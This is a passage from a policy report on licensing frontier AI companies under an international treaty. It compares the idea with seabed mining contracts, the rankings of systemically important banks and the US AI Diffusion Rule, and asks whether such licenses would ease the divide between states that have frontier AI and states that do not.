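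A licensed company would have those four months to prepare for losing the treaty's protection. If a national regulator had issued its license, the license would remain valid at home until the government changed the law, but other countries would no longer have to recognize it. The Vienna Convention protects some rights that a treaty has already created, but only those of the treaty's parties, which are states.

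If the license were a contract with an international body, it would not end automatically if the home state withdrew. But the body would lose that government's promise to admit inspectors and help enforce their decisions. The government could even forbid the company to admit the inspectors. The company would then have to break either the contract or the law, and it would almost certainly break the contract.

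The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether a company keeps its license when its home state leaves the treaty. If every license ended then, a careful company would lose its status because of its nationality, which a company tier is supposed to prevent. If licenses continued indefinitely, a government could escape its obligations while its companies kept their access to members' markets.

A fixed transition period, during which inspections had to continue, would be a reasonable compromise. The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects investment in energy, covers existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Italy left in 2016, but in 2022 arbitrators still ordered it to pay the British oil company Rockhopper about €190 million. A later committee annulled the award for reasons unrelated to Italy's exit. For AI, a year or two would be more sensible because safety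 assessments go out of date quickly.

A developer might instead try to keep its license by moving to a country that was still in the treaty. It would need to take its model weights with it, and an American developer doing this would be in a weaker legal position than Anthropic was in June. The Harvard Law Review essay says that answering a foreign user's questions probably isn't an export, but that giving access to the weights probably is a release of technology. The US government could therefore require an export license for the weights and refuse to grant it.

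## Three systems that license or rank companies across borders: seabed mining, large banks and US chip exports

Seabed mining companies have some choice over which state they answer to. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect metal-rich rocks from the Pacific floor, has contracts with the International Seabed Authority through two subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. A third subsidiary is asking the US government for permission to mine many of the same areas.

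The International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, is probably the closest thing to an international body that licenses companies for a whole industry. The Financial Stability Board lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Under a US rule of January 2025, the government would have approved companies to run large data centers abroad.

None of these three systems is a full company tier. A mining company needs a government to sponsor it. A listed bank gets extra duties but no extra rights. The chip rule was one country's law and depended on where a company had its headquarters.

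### Seabed mining

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed beyond national limits, and its minerals, the "common heritage of mankind". Most of the interest is in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the convention, anyone who wants to explore for or mine seabed minerals in this area needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The Authority had 172 members in March 2026, including 171 states and the European Union, according to its annual report (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The United States has never joined.

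#### How sponsorship works

The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) sets out who can apply. A company must have the nationality of a member state, or be under the effective control of that state or its nationals, and that state must sponsor it. If a different member state or its nationals control the company, that state must sponsor it too. The company also needs enough money and technical ability, and a satisfactory record under any earlier contracts.

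The sponsor must use its own legal system to make the company keep to its contract. If the sponsor has passed reasonable laws and taken reasonable steps to enforce them, it does not have to pay for damage the company still causes. Governments accept more responsibility than this for private companies in space.

Sponsorship depends on a company's nationality, but almost any nationality qualifies, and a company can acquire a new one by setting up a subsidiary. The international tribunal that hears seabed disputes addressed this risk in a 2011 advisory opinion, requested because of Nauru's plans to sponsor a contractor. It said that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same duties, because otherwise companies from rich countries might set up in poor ones to get easier rules. It called countries used this way "sponsoring States of convenience", after the shipping registries that attract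 owners in a similar way.

Once an applicant has a sponsor, the Authority must approve its plan if the plan meets the Authority's requirements, with a few exceptions such as an area that someone else already holds. A committee of experts reviews the plan first. If the committee recommends approval, the Authority's 36-member Council can refuse only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of four groups of states. One group consists of four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, so two of those four can prevent a refusal. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

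A sponsored company can also challenge a refusal before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber can decide whether the Authority exceeded its powers or broke its obligations, but it cannot replace the Authority's judgment with its own. A company tier for AI would need a similar court for rejected applicants.

#### The pioneer investors

Some companies and governments had already spent heavily on exploration, so the states that negotiated the convention also adopted a resolution creating a class of "pioneer investors". To qualify, most had to have spent at least $30 million on seabed work before 1 January 1983, but developing countries had two more years. The resolution named France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union, and described four multinational consortia by the nationalities of their members.

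Seabed mining rules favored early investors, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date favored states that already had nuclear weapons. Seven pioneer investors registered, each with a claim to an area that predated the International Seabed Authority. A 1994 agreement let them turn those claims into contracts without a new assessment. They had 36 months to apply, and a plan with the right certificate "shall be considered to be approved", according to the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (2019). Other early investors could use $30 million of past spending as proof of their financial and technical ability, and had a right to terms as good as the pioneers'.

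All seven pioneers still have their nodule contracts. An exploration contract lasts 15 years, and the Authority must extend it by up to five years at a time in either of two cases. The first is that the contractor has tried in good faith but could not finish preparing for reasons beyond its control, and the second is that mining would not yet be profitable. In March 2026 the Council gave six of the seven their third extension. Those six will have held exclusive rights for 30 years when these extensions end, and nobody has yet mined commercially.

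But the pioneers did not close the industry to others. Fourteen of today's 21 contractors came later, mostly to other parts of the seabed. AI developers do not compete for seabed sites, so an automatic license would give the first ones a different advantage, mostly that of skipping an examination that later companies had to pass.

#### Reserving half of each site

Under the convention's best-known sharing rule, an applicant must propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. It gives the Authority its maps, samples and measurements for both. The Authority then has 45 days to choose one part for itself or for developing countries, and the applicant gets the other. The applicant doesn't know which part it will keep, so it has a good reason to divide the area fairly.

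The reserved half comes with valuable survey data that the first company paid for. The Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, has first choice of these areas. If the Enterprise does not want one, a developing country or a company sponsored by one can apply. For two other kinds of deposit, polymetallic sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, the Authority later let applicants offer the Enterprise a share in a future joint venture instead of reserving an area.

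Seven of the current exploration contracts are for reserved areas. Their sponsors are China, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Kiribati, Nauru, Singapore and Tonga. China and Singapore count as developing countries here, although neither seems to need special access. The convention also requires a company in a reserved area to be under the effective control of a developing country. Yet Nauru's contractor, Nauru Ocean Resources, and Tonga's, Tonga Offshore Mining, both belong to a Canadian company, The Metals Company. The Authority's records list Nauru and Tonga as their only sponsors.

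A reserved site may be worth little to a country without the means to use it, as Kiribati's experience shows. In early 2025, its contractor, Marawa, lost its services agreement with DeepGreen Engineering, part of The Metals Company's group. Marawa asked the Authority to suspend its obligations until it found another partner and was still negotiating that December, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026).

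#### Monopoly limits that count states

The convention sets two limits on how much seabed a state and the companies it sponsors may hold. First, they may hold no more than 30 percent of a circle of 400,000 square kilometers around the proposed site, or 120,000 square kilometers. A typical nodule contract covers about 75,000 square kilometers, so a state could have one full-sized site in the circle but not two. Second, they may hold no more than 2 percent of all the seabed that is available and not reserved.

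Both limits add up areas by sponsoring state, so a company can still collect sites through several states. They also cover only nodules outside reserved areas. The Metals Company's contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga therefore don't count toward either limit, even though one group owns both contractors. The Authority can also waive the limits if it decides that a contract would not let a state monopolize seabed mining or shut others out. Counting by state made some sense when the main fear was that a few industrial countries would take the best sites. In an industry where the fear is about companies, a limit would have to count everything under common ownership.

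#### What the 1994 agreement took out

The original convention was much harder on mining companies. The United States and other industrial countries objected, and after nearly four years of talks, governments replaced the parts they disliked. The 1994 agreement made several changes to the sharing arrangements:

- **Technology.** A contractor had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not get it elsewhere. Some of the same duties applied to developing countries working in reserved areas. The new agreement dropped this and left buyers to look on the open market or form joint ventures, with the Authority able to ask contractors for help.
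- **Money for the Enterprise.** Member states no longer have to pay for its first mine, and it must start with joint ventures.
- **Production limits.** A formula based on world nickel demand would have capped output for up to 25 years and kept 38,000 tonnes a year for the Enterprise. No single plan could have produced more than 46,500 tonnes. All of this went.
- **The reserved half.** The company that surveyed a reserved area now has the first right to join the Enterprise in mining it. If the Enterprise does not apply within 15 years of the reservation, or of starting to operate independently if that is later, the company can apply for the area itself, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

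The Enterprise still has only an interim director and does not operate independently. The Authority's other help for poorer countries has been modest. Eleven contractors provided 70 training places in the year to March 2026, and there is no mining income to share. The concessions persuaded many industrial countries to join, but not the United States. As the world's largest economy in 1994, it would be guaranteed a Council seat under the agreement if it joined and wanted one.

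The same could easily happen with an AI treaty. Countries without frontier developers might accept it because it promises them access and money, and then lose those promises in a later negotiation to bring in the countries whose companies matter most.

#### Who has the contracts now

The Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force on 31 March 2026. The list it published the month before shows who holds them. The table counts a government's own contracts together with those it sponsors.

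| Sponsor or government contractor | Contractors | Contracts | In reserved areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Russia | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Belgium | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poland | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cook Islands, Jamaica, Kiribati, Nauru, Singapore and Tonga | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
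| Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechia, Poland, Russia and Slovakia together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **31** | **7** |

China, India, Russia and South Korea account for 14 of the 31 contracts, not counting Russia's share of the joint contract. Governments and ministries hold nine contracts directly, and French and German public institutes hold another four. So a system that was open to private companies from the start has attracted many states.

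The British contractor, UK Seabed Resources, kept its contracts through two changes of owner. It first belonged to the American defense company Lockheed Martin, which could take part through it although the United States was not a member of the Authority. Lockheed sold it to a Norwegian company, Loke, which went bankrupt in 2025, and Glomar Minerals then took it over. The Authority asked for an update and a revised program of work, and the British government confirmed that it would remain the sponsor. A rule that made a license lapse when control changes would be much stricter.

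The Authority supervises all this with 57 staff posts and a two-year budget of about $26 million. In 2025, its experts named three contractors, including Marawa and UK Seabed Resources, whose performance needed continued attention.

#### The American way around the Authority

All 31 contracts are for exploration, because the Authority has not finished its rules for mining, which it has worked on since 2014. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can give the Council two years to finish the rules. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the company's application. In 2021 Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people, used this provision to impose a deadline on the whole organization for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and the Council missed it.

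In 2025 the company sought a license from the United States instead. A 1980 US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license mining in international waters. In April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up the permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. The convention forbids members to recognize rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside the Authority's system. If members comply, a buyer in Japan might not be able to prove it legally owns metal from a mine with only an American license. That could hurt the company, but it would not stop the company from mining.

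The Authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were still complying with their contracts. The two subsidiaries took the Authority to the tribunal in June 2026, complaining that the process was unfair. On 18 July the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the companies' right to due process, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported.

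That same month the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' contract for five years because the company had met the criteria for renewal. So the group could keep its exclusive international rights while it sought American permission for the same seabed. Greenpeace called this a dangerous precedent. If companies have an enforceable right to renewal whenever they meet published criteria, a licensing body can't refuse a company because it is also dealing with a rival licensor, unless the criteria forbid that.

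NOAA has not yet approved everything the company wants. In August 2026 it published the subsidiary's combined application for an exploration license and a mining permit, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). On 30 September two conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the subsidiary. The Center for Biological Diversity complained in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA had not let the public see any of the relevant material.

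On 9 November The Metals Company expected a decision on its license and permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 percent that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Another company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) of Vancouver, is at an earlier step in the process. It announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant.

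The Authority's Council has put off negotiations on the mining rules until March 2027. By the end of its July session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. Some of the delay is deliberate, since many members don't want mining to start. A cautious international licensor can lose its licensees if a powerful country outside the system offers them a faster license. This risk would be greater for AI, because most of the companies are in the powerful country itself.

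### Large banks

The Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney compared to Altman's proposed AI forum, has published a list of global systemically important banks almost every year since 2011. In its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the board planned the next update for November 2026.

The 2025 list has 29 banks, the same ones as the year before:

- **United States (8):** JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, BNY and State Street
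- **China (5):** Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank and Bank of Communications
- **France (4):** BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, BPCE and Société Générale
- **United Kingdom (3):** HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered
- **Japan (3):** Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui
- **Canada (2):** Royal Bank of Canada and Toronto-Dominion
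- **Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland (1 each):** Deutsche Bank, ING, Santander and UBS

#### How a bank gets on the list

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, designed the scoring, which uses thirteen indicators in five categories: size, links with other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. Each category counts for a fifth of the score.

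For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percent. If the sample has $20 trillion of cross-border claims and one bank has $600 billion of them, its share is 3 percent and it scores 300. A bank with a 3 percent share on every indicator would score 300 overall. The cutoff is 130, although supervisors can use their judgment to add a bank that scores lower.

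The list then groups banks into buckets by score. A bank with a score of 300 falls in the second bucket, which requires extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. If those weighted assets came to $1 trillion, the bank would need another $15 billion of shareholders' money or similar funds to absorb losses. The requirement starts at 1 percent in the lowest bucket and would reach 3.5 percent in the highest, which is empty.

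In 2025 Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down one, largely because the complexity of their business had changed, according to the Financial Stability Board (2025). The same public formula thus moved an American and a Chinese company up in the same year, and no system for licensing or ranking AI companies has a comparable formula.

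#### National regulators impose the duties

The board cannot make a bank do anything. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025) explains that national authorities require the extra capital, in line with international standards. Listed banks must also have enough long-term debt and capital to absorb losses if they fail, plan for an orderly failure, and accept closer supervision. Governments can be stricter, as American regulators were in 2015 when they adopted a second formula that usually requires more capital from American banks than the international one.

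Banks on the list must hold more capital than unlisted banks doing the same business, so no country complains that its banks are missing. India, Brazil and all of Africa have no bank on the list, but their governments have no reason to see this as discrimination. Being listed may still help a bank a little if lenders take it as a sign that a government would rescue it.

Banks want low scores, and because the 2025 list used figures from the end of 2024, a bank could lower its score by shrinking some activities in December and expanding them again in January. In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year to reduce this "window dressing". An AI developer facing extra duties above a computation threshold would similarly want a low count. A developer seeking a valuable license would worry less about the count and more about looking safe, so the licensing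 body would have to check different claims.

The system's hardest test came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse, a listed bank, was close to collapse. Regulators had spent years preparing a plan to wind it down, but the Swiss government instead used emergency powers to arrange its sale to UBS, the country's other listed bank. The sale avoided a wider panic but left Switzerland with one even larger bank to worry about. It also showed that a home state could set aside agreed international procedures when it thought its own economy was in danger. Governments would probably behave similarly with a failing AI developer, and might rather merge it with a rival than let its models and staff go abroad.

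### The US rule on AI chips

The US Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025). According to the Federal Register, it also added controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

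#### Three groups of countries

The rule put 18 close allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Taiwan, in a top tier with almost unrestricted access to chips. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could get practically none. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India, Brazil, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

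Each middle-tier country had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which its government could double by making an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward the cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

#### Approved companies

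Large data-center operators could avoid the national caps by getting approval as companies. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds of approval, for universal and national validated end users. A company with universal approval could build data centers in top- and middle-tier countries without applying for a license each time. National approval covered one country and let the company install the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips there over two years.

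Universal approval came with limits on where the company could put its computing power. At least 75 percent had to stay in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent could go to any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For an American company with one million identical chips, the limits would have worked out as follows:

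| Location | Limit | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and close allies together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All middle-tier countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-tier country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company would need at least four middle-tier countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips, since three could take only 210,000. It could put 70,000 each in India, Brazil and the Emirates, for example, and 40,000 in Poland. The limit on each country would stop a company from moving its main operations to one with cheap electricity and generous subsidies, which was one of the rule's purposes.

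#### Why the address mattered

Suppose a Dutch company and a Polish company ran equally secure data centers. Only the Dutch company could apply for universal approval, because the Netherlands was in the top tier. The Polish company would need a separate national approval for each middle-tier country where it wanted to build. Setting up a Dutch subsidiary would not help, because the rule also considered where the ultimate parent company was headquartered. A Chinese company could not get either kind of approval.

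The Polish company would have had an advantage at home. With a national approval it could have put as many as 320,000 chips in Poland, while a universal approval would have limited a company with a million chips to 70,000 there. But American companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which build in many countries, had the most to gain from a single approval. They could have offered cloud services across the middle tier while local competitors applied country by country.

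So the rule ranked states first and companies second. It did have one advantage over the controls on Anthropic's models in 2026. Its standard was published, so companies could find out in advance what physical security, cybersecurity and reporting the department would demand.

#### Withdrawal and what came next

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. Its main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* now marks it as defunct. The rule therefore provides evidence about how a government might design such a system, but hardly any about how it would work.

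The Trump administration objected to the burden on American companies and said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The second complaint is the haves-and-have-nots objection, made here by the government of the country with the most to gain from the ranking. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, and Microsoft wanted the limits on middle-tier countries removed.

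The department promised a replacement. In the months that followed, the government relied on older export controls and on separate deals, which had different terms for different buyers:

- **The Gulf.** In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a large AI data-center project in Abu Dhabi. In November Commerce approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with conditions on security and reporting.
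- **Export packages.** An executive order in July 2025 set up a program to promote American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and software, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones to support.
- **China.** In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. A rule the next month replaced a presumption that Commerce would refuse such licenses with a case-by-case review, and capped the volume in relation to American sales.

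Under these arrangements, Chinese companies could hope to buy chips that the Diffusion Rule, which had put them in its lowest tier, would have denied them. Poland no longer had a cap. Dropping the formal tiers helped both, but it also left companies without a general standard to meet. G42's approval followed an agreement in which the Emirates promised to invest in American data centers at least as large as those they built at home. A small data-center company in Kenya could copy G42's security, but its government could hardly match that investment.

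## Whether company licenses would ease the divide between states with frontier AI and states without

A published standard for companies would let the Kenyan data-center firm compete on its security alone, however little its government could invest abroad. The Kenyan government might still object to the treaty, because states without frontier developers have three separate complaints about a divided system:

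- Unequal legal status: the treaty lets some states, or their companies, do things that others may not.
- Unequal access: some countries can use the technology, while others can't get it or could lose it overnight.
- Unequal say: some governments write the rules and the rest follow them.

A treaty can fix one of these problems without fixing the others. Japan, for example, has the lower status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty but built one of the world's largest fleets of nuclear reactors.

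The *Plan A* scenario would produce a similar split for AI, making access much more equal but doing almost nothing about countries' unequal say. The United States and China would raise a shared limit on AI capability together, and existing companies would sell the resulting models to the whole world. Other countries would get access, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth, but they would join only as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The blog's author, who wrote some of *Plan A*, calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary.

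### What governments without leading developers asked for in 2026

Rich countries mostly asked for access, especially after the US order of 12 June cut off Anthropic's newest models. At the G7 summit five days later, President Macron of France said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He called the order "strictly nationalist" and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

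In his closing remarks in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2026) proposed a platform on which democracies would set common standards and keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. He was asking more for France to be included in the favored group than for such groups to be abolished.

The leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, cites a diplomatic source who said the partners could be countries or companies. If they had been companies, the plan would have slightly resembled a company tier, except that Washington would have picked the members.

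Other governments concluded that they should depend less on the United States. Mark Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and told reporters that the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies.

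*Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026), a motion proposed in the Dutch parliament, says that the availability of AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. Members later asked the government whether an American decision alone had cut Dutch users off from a frontier model, with no European say and no way to appeal. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, Aerdts (2026) answered yes for the government and added that all users had lost access.

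The September 2026 call for stronger controls, which more than 30 countries eventually signed, dealt more with safety than with access. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at its launch on 21 September, and a 21st country had joined by the next day. The signers included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were among the countries that had not signed.

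*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) called for mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Its signers also asked that countries in every region have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A government that can't test a model has to trust someone else's results, so this request is about having a say in decisions as well as about safety. The signers added that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

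#### The UN dialogue in Geneva

Poorer countries wanted more than access to AI. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, predicted that the next divide would be over the capacity to develop, govern and adapt the technology. It asked for training, voluntary financing, technology transfer and stronger local institutions. The bloc is a slightly awkward representative for states without frontier AI because it includes China, which already has it.

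The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, complained in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risked depending on foreign AI trained partly on their own national data. It also insisted that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone. Even the European Union, which has far more computing power than most of the Group of 77, told the meeting in its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that it was building a "sovereign AI ecosystem".

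According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions that organizers received before the meeting. Most other groups put safety first. A licensing system is mainly a safety measure, so it would address those groups' top priority before that of governments.

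### The case for company licenses

The argument that licenses would ease the divide has four premises:

1. Governments mainly object to a ranking by nationality.
2. Company licenses name no nationality.
3. Companies from any country can qualify.
4. Licensed companies serve customers everywhere.

If all four were true, a country without a frontier developer would have little to complain about. Its companies could apply for licenses on the same terms as companies elsewhere, and its people could use the results in the meantime.

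#### Whether governments mainly object to the ranking

The statements of 2026 only weakly support the idea that company licenses would ease the divide. Macron and Carney wanted access, and the Group of 77 wanted money, training and infrastructure. None of them demanded the right to train a model above some threshold.

Some campaigners object to the companies themselves. Two coalitions told the Geneva meeting that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and control more than 90 percent of its data-center capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). These coalitions would be unlikely to welcome a treaty that gave the same corporations international licenses.

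No AI treaty yet denies any country the right to train a model, so governments have had no reason to ask for that right. They did object when a rule ranked them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put ten members of the European Union, including Spain, in its top tier and the other seventeen, including Portugal, in the middle tier. The European Commission complained the same day. Few of the seventeen were likely to reach their chip caps soon, but they still disliked being ranked below other members.

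The complaint about legal status is real, and company licenses address it better than any arrangement that sorts countries, because a Portuguese company and a Spanish one would face the same test. But legal status is only part of what states without frontier AI object to.

#### Who would write the standard

None of the four premises concerns unequal say, and company licenses could make that problem worse. Under jurisdictional certification, the Kenyan government at least decides which developers may do frontier work in Kenya. A company-tier license is valid in every member country, so Kenya would have to accept a licensed American developer even if Kenya's regulator had doubts. The Group of 77 told the Geneva meeting that member states must stay at the center of AI governance and keep their "policy space", some of which a full company tier would take away.

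Licensed companies would also be able to influence the rules in ways that most states can't. They would know the technology best, and they could challenge the licensing body's decisions. Company leaders already attend meetings that most governments don't, such as the G7 lunch. They also sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a body of about 44 members. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic serve on it alongside the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda and Nigeria.

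A treaty could license companies but give every member state an equal vote on the safety standard, even if nearly all the licensees were American. That would address states' unequal say quite directly. But the United States would be hard to persuade, because countries with no frontier developers could outvote it on the rules for its most valuable companies. An arrangement like the International Seabed Authority's Council, where the biggest investors can block some decisions, seems more likely.

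There might also be more than one licensing standard. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. If that organization and an American-led forum each licensed companies, a developer in Kenya might need two licenses, and Kenya's government would have to worry about offending China or the United States.

#### Whether neutral criteria are enough

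A rule can avoid mentioning nationality and still favor particular countries. Under a 1965 agreement with the United States, for example, Canada let certain carmakers import vehicles duty-free from anywhere if they also built enough in Canada. The conditions referred to companies and their production, but they used the mid-1960s as a baseline, and in 1989 Canada closed the list to new companies. The list included General Motors, Ford and Chrysler but not Toyota or Honda, although both had built Canadian factories by then.

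Japan and the European Union took the case to the World Trade Organization. In 2000 its Appellate Body ruled that the exemption discriminated in practice, because the companies on the list imported mostly from their own affiliates in a few countries.

Officials could also exclude some companies from an AI license without meaning to, by adopting conditions that sound like reasonable safety measures. The license might require chips with monitoring features that only Nvidia sells, which Chinese companies often can't buy. It might require staff security checks that only a few governments can carry out. It might require several years of safe operation at the frontier, which no new company could show.

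Neutral wording still has some value because an excluded company can cite it to challenge its exclusion, as Japan could in the car case. A Polish data-center operator had no such wording to cite under the Diffusion Rule.

A common test could also save small developers money. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that shared evaluation methods would let developers in less advanced countries show that they comply with several sets of rules without paying for repeated certification. A license that works in every member country should help a developer in Ghana more than it helps OpenAI, because OpenAI can afford to deal with twenty regulators and the Ghanaian developer probably can't.

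#### Whether licensees serve customers everywhere

A license lets a company do frontier work, but it does not require the company to sell the results to anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse to offer their services in China. Before the June order, Anthropic had let organizations in "more than 15 countries" use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their computer systems, according to The Jerusalem Post. The organizations worked in fields such as health care, power and water. This access was useful, but Anthropic chose who got it, and most countries had no organization among those chosen.

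The home state can also cut off foreign customers, as it did that month, unless it has promised in a treaty not to. That promise would protect those customers almost as well if national regulators issued the licenses. Access therefore depends much more on what governments promise one another than on who holds the license.

Companies have a strong reason to sell abroad because it spreads the cost of training over more customers. Governments have also begun asking for wide availability in the pledges companies sign. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the parties to the Paris Call describe a common responsibility to build AI that is "widely available to all".

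A model on the market is of little use to a hospital without reliable power or staff who can run it. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from business groups at Geneva, says that companies are investing to expand access, but that access to technology alone is not enough.

Licensing could even reduce some countries' access to frontier AI by restricting open-weight models. Chatham House describes governments choosing between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. The open models suit many poorer countries because anyone can download them, adapt them to local languages and keep them, whatever the American or Chinese government later decides. A safety-minded licensing body would probably be strict about publishing weights, because a release cannot be undone. If it refused permission to release the best open models, countries without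 developers would lose the only kind of frontier access that nobody can switch off, and they might reasonably see licensing as another form of the same divide.

### Where the qualifying companies would be

Under a well-drafted rule, companies from any country can qualify for a license, but very few countries today have a company that would seek one.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, compared computing capacity in October 2025, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit:

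| Location | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Approximate share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 75% |
| China | 231,000 | 15% |
| Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK together | 79,000 | 5% |

That leaves perhaps 4 or 5 percent for everyone else, including India, South Korea and the Gulf states. The UN's scientific panel reported the same American and Chinese shares among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to Tanner and colleagues. Outsiders don't know about every data center, so the real shares could differ by several points, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

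The figures count computers by location, not by who controls them. If Microsoft builds a data center in Norway, Norway's share rises but Norway gains no frontier developer.

Investment is just as uneven. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China to spend nearly $100 billion. They estimated the European Union's commitments to public AI computing at a little over €20 billion, spread over several years.

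#### Counting the states with a licensee

If every developer above a threshold applied for a license and got one, the number of states with a licensee would depend heavily on the threshold.

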